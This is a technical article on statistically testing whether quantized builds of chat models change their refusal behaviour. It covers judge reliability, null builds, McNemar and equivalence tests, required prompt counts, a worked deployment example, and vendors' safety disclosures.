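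These results apply to an unusual set of replies. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only replies that a separate judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which almost any judge classifies correctly. By the published counts, people found just 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%, although the paper seems to have swapped the two percentages. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless reply in the test, and the other four judges often made the same mistake. The people were also told to judge willingness to comply, so they could count useless instructions as harmful, while a judge may score replies on whether the instructions would work.

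Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched a person's on 93 of 100 replies drawn at random, but on only 15 of 25 replies chosen from categories that were likely to be difficult. The judge had reported high confidence in every label the person checked, including the wrong ones, so its confidence could not be used to find its mistakes.

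A judge can be accurate overall and still be close to guessing on hard replies. Suppose it is right on 99% of 900 easy replies and 55% of 100 hard ones. It then gets 946 of the 1,000 right, or about 95%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, helps somewhat. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise*, the judge agreed with the human labels on 78% of replies for one model and 90% for another, but kappa was nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.52. The 90% figure looks better mainly because most of that model's replies belonged to one category, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 79%.

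A high agreement rate can also hide errors that are mostly in one direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with human labels on 200 replies, 100 that GPT-4o-mini had judged safe and 100 it had judged unsafe. The judgments matched the human labels on 93% of replies, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements GPT-4o-mini had called an unsafe reply safe. So 13% of the replies it judged safe were actually unsafe. If the same error rates held for a model with only 5% of its replies judged unsafe, the real unsafe rate would be around 17%.

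Judges tend to fail on the same replies, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. In the coin-flip study, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% when the other three judges were all wrong. The 90% agreement between Kadadekar's two judges is therefore good evidence that another judge would produce similar results, but weaker evidence that the labels are correct.

Only the replies whose labels changed after compression contribute to the net change. An evaluator may know that a judge is right on 95% of all replies but not how often it is right on these. They may be no harder to label than other replies, since a single changed token can turn a plain refusal into a plain answer, which any judge should detect. But they also include every case where the two models' replies were equally safe and only the judge's verdict changed. Abbas and colleagues suggest having people label both models'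 replies wherever the outcome changes, which would directly test whether the judge's errors differ between the baseline and the compressed model.

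## Telling a real safety change from noise

Labels can also flip for reasons unrelated to compression. A model with unchanged weights can refuse different prompts when the hardware or random seed changes. A flip count is therefore evidence about compression only if we know how many labels would have flipped without it.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions, using the same command. On 1.3% of the questions, the answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Switching to a different program, a different graphics card or a single card instead of eight flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of the answers. The answers vary because computers round after every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different machines add numbers in different orders. When two tokens are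 almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

The number of flips is also a poor guide to whether a model has got worse. An 8-bit build of the same model flipped 8.7% of the answers with almost no change in accuracy. Another version kept the weights at 16 bits but rounded the key-value cache, and the attention calculations that use it, to 8 bits. It flipped 9.0% of the answers, but its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test whether the flips go in one direction more often than the other. That is the right test for deterioration, but someone who needs the build to refuse the same prompts as the original may also care about how many flips there are beyond what a rerun of the original would produce.

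### An 8-bit copy as a null build

A null build is a copy of a model that should behave like the original. Comparing the two shows how many labels change anyway. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) used 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B as null builds. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

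The main test, described earlier, supplied the start of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. A copy of the model with its refusals removed wrote these openings, and a judge model labelled the replies. Rerunning the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B and Llama on 100 of these prompts reproduced every reply exactly, so the software added no noise. The table shows how much each build's rate of harmful replies changed from its 16-bit baseline, in percentage points.

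| Model | Identical replies, 8-bit | Labels changed, 8-bit | Harmful replies, 8-bit | Labels changed, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 8-bit copies produced different text for most prompts and changed 3% to 10% of the labels, but none of them significantly changed the rate of harmful replies. Even at 4 bits, where almost a fifth of Llama's labels changed, its overall rate of harmful replies stayed the same. Many replies in this test are close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a slightly different early token can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

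### Two changes that stood out from the noise

There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build gave more harmful replies, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The judge found harmful content in 24.2% of its replies, up 6.2 points from 18.0%, but missed many replies that were cut off when they had only begun to comply. Using Kaya's own labels, the estimated rise was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. That estimate depends heavily on a few labels, because Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's labels differed but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found no harm. Each of those 25 represents about 16 prompts, so one pair with a changed label moves the estimate by 2.8 points.

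Llama's 4-bit build changed on the other test, where the models write the start of their own replies. It complied with 34.8% of the 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. The 8-bit build's rate fell by 1.3 points, which chance could explain. The 4-bit build's refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points, so it had probably not become better at recognising harm.

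Kaya first noticed Llama's drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, then predicted its direction and tested it on the 400 new ones. Retesting matters because results that stand out at first often do so partly by luck and shrink on new data. On the first 200 prompts, for example, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than its baseline, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 5,000 tries. On the new prompts, the rise was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

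### Shuffled, mirrored and scaled errors

Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding might have changed these models in the same way. To test this, Kaya added altered versions of the rounding error to the 16-bit weights. The rounding error is each rounded weight minus the original. For example, if rounding turns the weights 0.33, −0.80, 0.17 and 0.04 into 0.30, −0.80, 0.20 and 0, the errors are −0.03, 0, +0.03 and −0.04. *Mirroring* reverses the signs of the errors, *shuffling* moves them to different weights in the same block, and *scaling* halves or doubles them. Kaya also replaced the errors with random numbers of the same overall size.

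The last two columns show how many points each version added to Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations and to Llama's compliance with jailbreaks.

| Error added | Example weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | 0.30, −0.80, 0.20, 0 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half | 0.315, −0.80, 0.185, 0.02 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | 0.27, −0.80, 0.23, −0.04 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | 0.36, −0.80, 0.14, 0.08 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
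| Shuffled, three versions | 0.33, −0.84, 0.14, 0.07 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | – | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, so neither model has a strong general tendency to change in the direction its 4-bit build did. Scaling the real error changed behaviour almost in proportion, and mirroring it reversed the direction of the change. Neither mirrored result is significant on its own, but both differ clearly from the result for the real build. Kaya concludes that each change depends on the particular rounding error. Ordinary noise doesn't explain Llama's result either, because noise should have pulled its 45% compliance rate towards 50%.

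This doesn't show that rounding errors are worse than other errors of the same size. Three of the six shuffled and random versions changed Llama's rate by six points or more, with two lowering it and one raising it. The real error had a larger effect than any of these, but six draws give only a rough idea of how much such errors usually change the rate, and Kaya's uncertainty ranges cover the choice of prompts, not the choice of random errors. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, where no shuffled or random version changed the rate by more than 2.7 points.

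The half-strength error cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but raised the average loss by only 0.005 nats per token, a 0.5% rise in perplexity. Kaya measured the loss on the baseline's own replies to harmless prompts, and says a perplexity check would probably miss the error.

Other 4-bit formats round differently, and their effects differed too. AWQ, at the same number of bits per weight, raised Qwen's harmful continuations by 4.8 points but hardly changed Llama's compliance. The Q4_K_M format from llama.cpp produced no significant change in either model, though it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. MXFP4 damaged Qwen's average likelihood more than any of these but barely changed its rate of harmful continuations. Kaya found nothing that predicted which builds would change. Movement along the refusal direction came closest, but several builds moved along it without behaving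 differently.

These results come from three models with three or four billion weights, two of them from the same developer. Kaya ran the full set of controls only on the two model-test combinations that had shown a change. Each model wrote one reply per prompt, usually of at most 128 tokens. The judge was itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen family, and Kaya was the only human labeller.

### Random sampling

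Kaya's main tests always picked the most likely token, but most chat programs pick tokens partly at random, which changes many more labels. With random sampling, two runs of the same 16-bit Llama disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts with supplied openings, while a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. Neither gap was significant, so when single sampled replies from the two models get different labels, that is almost no evidence that compression caused the difference.

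In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this variation in four uncompressed models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. At temperature 1, the five replies received mixed labels on 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model. These rates are higher than two runs would give, because five replies have more chances to differ.

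Even at temperature 0, where the program should always pick the same token, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts received mixed labels. The judge caused some of this variation. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those prompts.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen compared the labels of single replies with the majority label of all five replies to the same prompt. They matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The true reliability is probably a little lower, since each single reply also counted towards the majority. Labels were unstable mainly in certain subjects. Across all temperatures, the most common label covered less than 80% of the replies for 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, but at least 80% for all 15 prompts about self-harm.

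Using the same temperature for both models doesn't fully equalise their randomness. *TempQuant* (2026) points out that quantization can change how widely a model spreads its probabilities, and therefore how randomly it picks tokens at a given temperature.

### Prompts that share a batch

To save time, programs usually process several prompts together in a batch. Abbas and colleagues found that models loaded with the 8-bit LLM.int8() method give answers that depend on which prompts share a batch. They gave six small models 500 questions in several arrangements. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits and 0.4% with the 4-bit NF4 method. In two models, rearranging the 8-bit batches changed more answers than switching from 16 bits to 8 bits did.

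Even the blank tokens added to make prompts equally long changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit answers. This seems to happen because LLM.int8(), unlike NF4, rounds the signals inside the network as well as the weights, which can turn tiny numerical differences into different answers.

Refusals also depended on the batch. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of the 520 AdvBench prompts, 35 of SmolLM2-1.7B's labels changed at 8 bits but only one changed at 16 bits. The 8-bit version lost 15 refusals and gained 20, so its overall refusal rate barely moved. But in both orders, that rate was nine or ten percentage points higher than the 16-bit version's. That is a real change, so an evaluator can't treat an 8-bit copy as a null build without first checking that its overall rates match those of the 16-bit model.

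At 16 bits, changing the batch has very little effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that it altered 0.51% of safety labels in three small models. Kadadekar read 63 candidate flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had mislabelled. Kadadekar also reran 55 flips from both safety and ordinary questions. Standard software reproduced 22 of them, while a version that makes results independent of the batch reproduced none.

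### McNemar's test

If compression has no overall effect on refusal, each changed prompt is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks whether the actual split is too lopsided for that. Kaya's percentages and counts for Llama on the 400 jailbreak prompts give this table:

| | 4-bit build refuses | 4-bit build complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline refuses** | 207 | 13 | 220 |
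| **Baseline complies** | 54 | 126 | 180 |
| **Total** | 261 | 139 | 400 |

("Refuses" here includes any reply that doesn't do what the prompt asked.) The 333 prompts on which the models agree say nothing about the direction of the change, so the test ignores them. With b = 13 and c = 54, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 41² / 67 = 25.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The exact calculation, based on 67 fair coin tosses, gives a p-value of 0.00000045, meaning a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in two million tries.

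In the null build, Llama's 8-bit copy, about 57 of the 562 labels changed in the test with supplied openings. By Kaya's percentages, roughly 25 replies became harmful and 32 stopped being harmful. This is an ordinary split, with a statistic of 0.86 and a p-value of about 0.4.

Pairing the results by prompt makes the test much more sensitive. Treating Llama's 45.0% and 34.8% as results from two separate sets of 400 prompts would give a p-value of about 0.003. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

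Evaluators who run many tests will get some small p-values by luck. Kaya used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build stopped refusing 27 plain harmless requests and started refusing 11 others, for a p-value of 0.014. With six tests in the group, the corrected value is 0.083, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Kaya didn't correct the results for harmless requests written like jailbreaks, where Llama started refusing 17 and stopped refusing five (p = 0.017). Holm's correction across the six tests on those prompts raises that value to 0.085. The evidence that Llama refused more harmless lookalikes is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it complied with fewer jailbreaks.

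A significant result also doesn't identify the cause. Kübler and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 57.2% to 17.7% in a 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B, large enough for any significance test to detect. The fall was much smaller when they loaded the same file in another program, which points to a software bug.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A test with few prompts can miss a large change. Suppose a build loses six refusals and gains four on 100 harmful prompts. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.75, which is far from significant. But the 95% interval for the net change runs from about −8 points to +4, so the build may well have lost a substantial share of its refusals. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that, in general, failing to find a difference does not necessarily support a claim of equivalence.

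No test can prove that a difference is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that researchers can instead choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the equivalence margin, and test whether they can rule out anything that large. It gives the example of back pain scored from 0 to 100, where patients start to feel slightly better after a change of about nine points. For a compressed model, the margin might be a change of two or five percentage points in the refusal rate.

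The usual method is *two one-sided tests*, which researchers commonly use to show that two versions of a drug are equivalent. As *Equivalence Tests* describes it, one test checks whether the result is surprisingly far above the lower limit, and the other whether it is surprisingly far below the upper limit. For a paired comparison with n prompts, an observed change d and a margin m, both of these must exceed 1.645:

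(d + m) / SE and (m − d) / SE, where SE = √((churn − d²) / n)

This is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the change to lie entirely between −m and +m.

In the test with supplied openings, Llama's 4-bit build had a churn of 18.5% and a net change of zero on 562 prompts, which gives a standard error of 1.81 points. With the five-point margin Kaya had chosen, both test statistics are 5 / 1.81 = 2.76, and the build passes the equivalence test. With a two-point margin, they are 1.10, and it fails. Kaya's own labels give a 90% interval from −9.1 to +10.7 points, so they don't establish equivalence even with the five-point margin.

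The same equivalence test also weakens the good result for Q4_K_M. Llama's compliance with jailbreaks rose by 2.5 points in that format, which is not a significant change. But the 90% interval extends slightly above five points, so the build narrowly fails the test.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.29 points of accuracy on 20,282 questions when its cache and attention calculations were rounded to 8 bits. The loss was significant (p = 0.025), but the model would easily pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin.

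Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because the choice can change the conclusion. Abbas and colleagues tested 80 changes in calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They found 48 of the changes equivalent to zero with a margin of 0.02, and 68 with a margin of 0.03. They chose margins several times larger than the difference between two runs of the same model and well below the largest loss they had seen. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

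### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of items:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / m)² ≈ 6.18 × churn / m²

The 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly passing a build at 5%, and the 0.842 gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success if the models are truly equivalent. Singh developed the method for accuracy, but it applies to any yes-or-no label, including refusal. With a churn of 10%, a margin of two points requires 1,546 prompts and a margin of five points requires 248. With a churn of 18%, close to what Kaya measured for two of the 4-bit builds, those margins require 2,783 and 446 prompts.

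These numbers are optimistic, because a build has to pass both tests. If each test fails a truly equivalent build 20% of the time, the build passes both only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,141 prompts for the two-point margin and 343 for the five-point one. A small real difference takes even more prompts. If the build's true refusal rate has dropped by one point and the margin is two, only one point of room remains, and Singh's formula gives 6,183 prompts.

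Few common sets of safety prompts are that large. The table shows the smallest margin each set could support at 10% churn. The HarmBench margin is based on the 320 requests that Xu and colleagues used, and the Do-Not-Answer margin on the 939 that Al Hakim and colleagues used.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Margin by Singh's formula | Margin for an 80% chance of passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 200 | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |
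| XSTest, harmless | 250 | 5.0 points | 5.9 points |
| HarmBench | 320 | 4.4 points | 5.2 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | 3.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |

None of these prompt sets supports a two-point margin. Combining several sets helps only if their prompts are really different. Larsen had to remove duplicates and near-duplicates before pooling AdvBench and HarmBench. Kaya treated SORRY-Bench as 120 questions when calculating uncertainty, because many of its prompts are rewordings of the same request. Sampling several replies to one prompt improves the estimate for that prompt, but it doesn't replace new prompts.

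The formula also requires fewer prompts when fewer responses flip. At 1% churn, 155 prompts are enough for a two-point margin, and blunt requests can produce churn that low. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed its response to only 0.8% of the AdvBench prompts after 4-bit loading. A build can therefore pass a strict equivalence test on AdvBench that doesn't show how it handles borderline requests.

To detect damage, Kübler and colleagues recommend the opposite, which is to keep the items that the uncompressed model answers inconsistently. They ran an uncompressed model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness, and dropped the 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions still included 2,116 of the 2,472 that flipped when the model was compressed to 4 bits. Refusal tests could use the same method, though the refusal rate on the remaining prompts would not describe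 the full set.

### Two builds made by the same method

Testing more prompts reduces the uncertainty about one build, but not about how another build made by the same method would behave. GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text to decide how to round, so a different sample produces different rounding errors. Singh made five builds with each method for each of four models. Every build used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from the same collection of web text, and the two methods always received identical passages. Singh compared the two methods on MMLU and GSM8K, which gave eight combinations of model and test.

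The table shows GPTQ's score minus AWQ's for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, for the eight comparisons mentioned earlier. Redrawing the passages reversed the ranking in five of them.

| Test | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| GSM8K | +2.3 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −3.6 | −3.4 |

Some of the reversals on GSM8K may be noise, because Singh used only 1,000 of its problems. The reversal on MMLU can't be noise, because MMLU has 14,042 questions. At the average churn between the two methods, the standard error on MMLU is about 0.36 points, so the difference between the methods is at least five standard errors from zero in both the third and fourth draws. Under McNemar's test, AWQ would be significantly better with one sample of text and GPTQ with another. These results would be correct for the files tested but wouldn't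 settle which method is better.

Averaging over all five draws gave a more stable ranking. When Singh repeatedly resampled the draws and the questions, the order of the averages reversed in less than 5% of resamples for six of the eight combinations.

Singh measured accuracy, not refusal, but Kaya's results suggest that refusal could vary in the same way. Rearranging the same rounding errors in three ways changed Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points. Published safety comparisons usually test one file per method, so the choice of file may explain some of their disagreements about whether GPTQ or AWQ weakens refusal.

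## What an adequate safety evaluation of a compressed model includes

A safety evaluation of a compressed model should test the file that people will run, compare it with the original prompt by prompt, and count errors in both directions. In practice that means nine requirements:

1. Test the exact build in the program that will run it, with the same conversation markers and sampling settings. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B lost far more refusals with the 8-bit cache formats of a real serving program than with a simulated 8-bit cache.
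2. Give the same prompts to the build, its baseline and a null build. Some labels change even when compression does no harm, and the null build shows how many.
3. Include blunt harmful requests, borderline harmful requests, harmless requests that look risky, and ordinary requests. Each kind can reveal a failure that the others miss.
4. Report refusals lost and refusals gained, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Losses and gains can cancel out in a refusal rate.
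5. Have people label replies from both the baseline and the build. A judge whose accuracy changes after compression can create a false change in safety or hide a real one.
6. Label garbled replies separately. Otherwise a broken model can look very safe or very dangerous, depending on the judge.
7. Break the results down by subject and by the groups of people that the prompts mention. A large loss in one category can disappear in the average.
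8. Declare the equivalence margin before running the test. Anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that the build passes.
9. Publish the label for every prompt. Nobody can count flips or repeat the test from two averages.

The scoring settings must also match. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised an uncompressed model's score on grade-school maths from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though its replies were the same.

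Abbas and colleagues end their study of small models with similar advice. They recommend having people label a sample of replies, including some on which the phrase detector and the classifier disagree, then publishing both sets of automatic results and accounting for the detector's error in the final estimate. For 8-bit loading with LLM.int8(), they recommend processing one prompt at a time, as a phone would, or at least keeping the batches identical.

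Evaluators can score multiple-choice tests in two ways, and the choice can change the measured effect of compression. They can list the options and check which letter the model picks, or they can use *cloze scoring*, which shows the model only the question and measures the probability it gives to the text of each answer. On a test of telling correct answers from invented ones, 4-bit loading raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 9.8 points under one version of cloze scoring and lowered it by 13.6 points under letter scoring. Some of the small models tested choose letters largely by position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came last.

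Abbas and colleagues therefore prefer cloze scoring for small models, but only with more than one adjustment for answer length, because the 9.8-point gain shrank to 0.8 points under a different adjustment. They advise saving the raw score of every option so that others can apply a different scoring rule. They also warn that a higher calibration error may only mean that the model now favours one answer. The largest increase in calibration error they found was in a model whose share of "yes" answers had dropped from 58% to 19%.

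### A worked example

In an invented example, a company wants to put a chat model with three billion weights on a phone, where a 4-bit build takes up about 1.7 GB instead of 6 GB. On 5,000 benchmark questions, the original model scores 63.1% and the 4-bit build scores 62.8%. Perplexity rises from 8.10 to 8.29, or 2.3%. By the usual standard, these changes are small enough for the company to ship the build.

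The company then collects 4,200 different prompts for a safety test. Before running it, the company decides that the refusal rate may move by up to two percentage points on blunt harmful and ordinary requests, and up to three on borderline harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. It expects up to 15% of the labels to change on the last two kinds. With that many changes, an equivalence test needs about 1,430 prompts of each of those two kinds for an 80% chance of passing a build whose refusal rate hasn't really changed, so the company uses 1,500 of each.

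The 4-bit build runs on the phone in the company's app, which always picks the most likely token, so one reply per prompt is enough. The baseline is too large for the phone and runs on a server. The null build, an 8-bit copy, also runs on the phone, so any change caused by the app rather than by 4-bit rounding should appear in the 8-bit copy too.

On the borderline harmful requests, the judge's labels give this table:

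| | Build refuses | Build answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline refuses** | 885 | 165 | 1,050 |
| **Baseline answers** | 84 | 366 | 450 |
| **Total** | 969 | 531 | 1,500 |

On the harmless lookalikes, they give this one:

| | Build refuses | Build answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline refuses** | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| **Baseline answers** | 113 | 1,207 | 1,320 |
| **Total** | 243 | 1,257 | 1,500 |

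The build refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. McNemar's statistic is 26.3 for the first table and 24.3 for the second, both far above the significance threshold of 3.84. The next table shows the equivalence tests for all four kinds of prompt. A build passes if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin.

| Prompts | Number | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change in points (90% interval) | Margin | Result |
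|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful | 600 | 5 | 2 | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.2) | 2 | Pass |
| Borderline harmful | 1,500 | 165 | 84 | −5.4 (−7.1 to −3.7) | 3 | Fail |
| Harmless lookalikes | 1,500 | 50 | 113 | +4.2 (+2.8 to +5.6) | 3 | Fail |
| Ordinary | 600 | 1 | 2 | +0.2 (−0.3 to +0.6) | 2 | Pass |

The compressed build would have passed a test that used only blunt harmful requests. It would also have passed if judged by a single refusal rate for all 4,200 prompts, which fell from 43.5% to 43.0%. The null build changed 84 labels on the borderline requests and 66 on the lookalikes, but its net change was 0.3 points on each and it passed both tests, so neither the app nor ordinary noise is likely to explain the compressed build's results.

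The company next checks the judge's labels. Two people label both replies for all 249 borderline requests whose label changed, plus 100 of the 1,251 whose label didn't. They find no real change in 42 of the 249 pairs. The judge had mislabelled the baseline's reply in 20 of those and the build's in 22, so its errors don't favour either model. Among the 100 unchanged pairs, they find one lost refusal and one gained refusal that the judge missed, and each represents about 12.5 of the 1,251 requests. With these corrections, the build lost about 154 refusals and gained 79, for a net loss of 5.0 points. The 90% interval widens to roughly −7.5 to −2.5, because the estimate now depends heavily on those two pairs, but the build still fails.

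A check for repetitive text flags four of the build's replies as garbled and none of the baseline's. Four replies are too few to change any of these results, however the company labels them.

Breaking the results down by subject shows where the build got worse. The borderline requests cover five subjects, with 300 prompts each. The build lost 71 refusals and gained 12 on fraud and hacking, and lost 94 and gained 72 on the other four subjects combined. Of the 63 extra refusals of harmless prompts, 34 were on the 300 prompts that mention a religion or nationality.

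A firmer system prompt would not fix this build, because the model became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer (d′ fell from 1.70 to 1.36 on the borderline requests and lookalikes), while its overall tendency to refuse (the criterion) hardly changed.

The company doesn't ship the build. Other 4-bit copies of the model may still pass, since Kaya found that one 4-bit format can change a model's refusals while another leaves them alone. Trying another format is a sensible next step, and the company can reuse the baseline's replies. But the more builds the company tries, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by chance. Suppose ten builds are each just bad enough that they should fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%, so the company should retest a build that passes after several failures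 on a new set of prompts.

### How published claims compare

Claims that a compressed model matches its original rarely come with this kind of evidence, even for accuracy. Singh collected 17 such claims from papers introducing compression methods, official model cards and vendors' documentation, then excluded one that didn't meet the selection rule. None of the remaining 16 included a margin set in advance or question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, though three came with question-by-question results for other tasks. Ten claims used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave only a measured result.

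Sample size was a smaller problem. Singh could not assess five of the claims, mostly because the source left out the baseline or the number of questions, or showed its results only in a chart. Ten of the other 11 claims used enough questions for a two-point margin. The remaining claim, from the GPTQ paper, used 1,838 questions when the estimated requirement was 2,010. That requirement assumed 13% churn, which Singh had to estimate from other models because no source reported it. If churn were 11.9%, 1,838 questions would have been enough.

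Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and many are probably true, but readers can't check them. Sixteen claims are too few to represent the field, and all of them concern quality rather than refusal.

Many evaluations are also inconclusive even when their detailed results are public. Of the 309 tests of newer builds in Singh's collection, 17.2% showed equivalence within two points, 6.1% showed a significant difference, and 77.7% showed neither. Three tests showed both equivalence and a significant difference.

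Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net change.
4. Compare the number of items tested with the number required.
5. Release the result for every item.

Fuller reporting can take little extra work. Singh applied it to the earlier comparison of GPTQ and AWQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B without running anything new. In addition to the two scores that a report would usually give, the fuller version includes the churn between the builds and states that the test used 1,000 questions, fewer than the 2,730 required for a two-point margin.

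Singh's standard is for questions with an answer key. A refusal test also needs evidence that the labels are right, and prompts that the model could fail. Publishing every reply could spread harmful instructions. Evaluators can avoid this as Kaya did, by releasing the labels with prompt numbers and withholding the models' replies to harmful prompts.

### What Google and Meta disclose

Two major developers have released official quantized builds with detailed size figures but only general statements about safety. In its June 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google says the compressed builds preserve the capabilities and quality people expect from Gemma 4. The announcement covers a 4-bit format for every model and a smaller format for phones, which stores some parts of the model at 2 bits. It gives no refusal rates or other safety results.

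Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 reports major safety improvements over earlier Gemma models, "minimal policy violations" at every model size, and few unjustified refusals, all without external filters. Covering both kinds of error is good practice, but the card gives no numbers for these results and doesn't separate the quantized builds from the 16-bit originals.

These builds also differ from most that researchers have tested. Google used *quantization-aware training*, which simulates rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it. Kaya's experiments, for example, didn't include such builds. This method might preserve refusals better than rounding a finished model, but the extra training could also change them.

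Testing one official build would not cover the rest. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the phone format mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights and rounds activations to 8 bits, while the other format rounds weights in blocks. Google also publishes unquantized weights from this training for conversion into other formats, so third parties will make some of the files that users run.

Meta makes a more direct claim about its 4-bit builds of the one- and three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 models. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta describes them as "functionally equivalent" to the 16-bit versions and says they have "the same levels of trust and safety" as other Llama models because it trained and evaluated them with its own data and frameworks. In the 2024 release post, Meta says it applied the same quality and safety requirements as for the originals.

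Meta may well have tested refusals, but a shared training and evaluation process gives reason to expect similar safety without measuring it. The claim also covers four builds made in two very different ways. For one build of each size, Meta simulated rounding during another full round of fine-tuning and then trained the model on preferences. For the other, it used SpinQuant, which rotates the numbers in each layer before rounding, and chose the rotations using WikiText-2. There is no obvious reason for both methods to affect refusals equally, so readers would need results for each build.

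### Cost, filters and 8-bit builds

A full evaluation is a modest amount of work for a company but a lot for a volunteer who uploads a dozen builds of every new model. In the invented example, the three versions generate 12,600 replies. If each reply has 150 tokens and the phone generates 15 tokens a second, the 4-bit build needs about 12 hours for its share. The two people each read 698 replies, which takes each of them about 12 hours at a minute per reply.

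Pairing reduces the number of test items an evaluation needs. At the typical churn in Singh's collection, a two-point margin needs 1,855 items with pairing and 7,722 without it. The choice of margin matters about as much, since halving it to one point raises the paired requirement to 7,420 items.

A company that uses an external filter to block harmful requests or replies still needs to test the compressed build. Meta says its quantized Llama builds are fully compatible with one such filter, Llama Guard 3. Filters reduce the number of harmful replies users see, but compression can still raise that number by the same proportion as it would without a filter. Suppose 5% of the baseline's replies to some set of requests are harmful, compared with 10% of the build's, and a filter catches 80% of harmful replies from either model. Users would then see harmful replies 1% of the time from the baseline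 and 2% of the time from the build.

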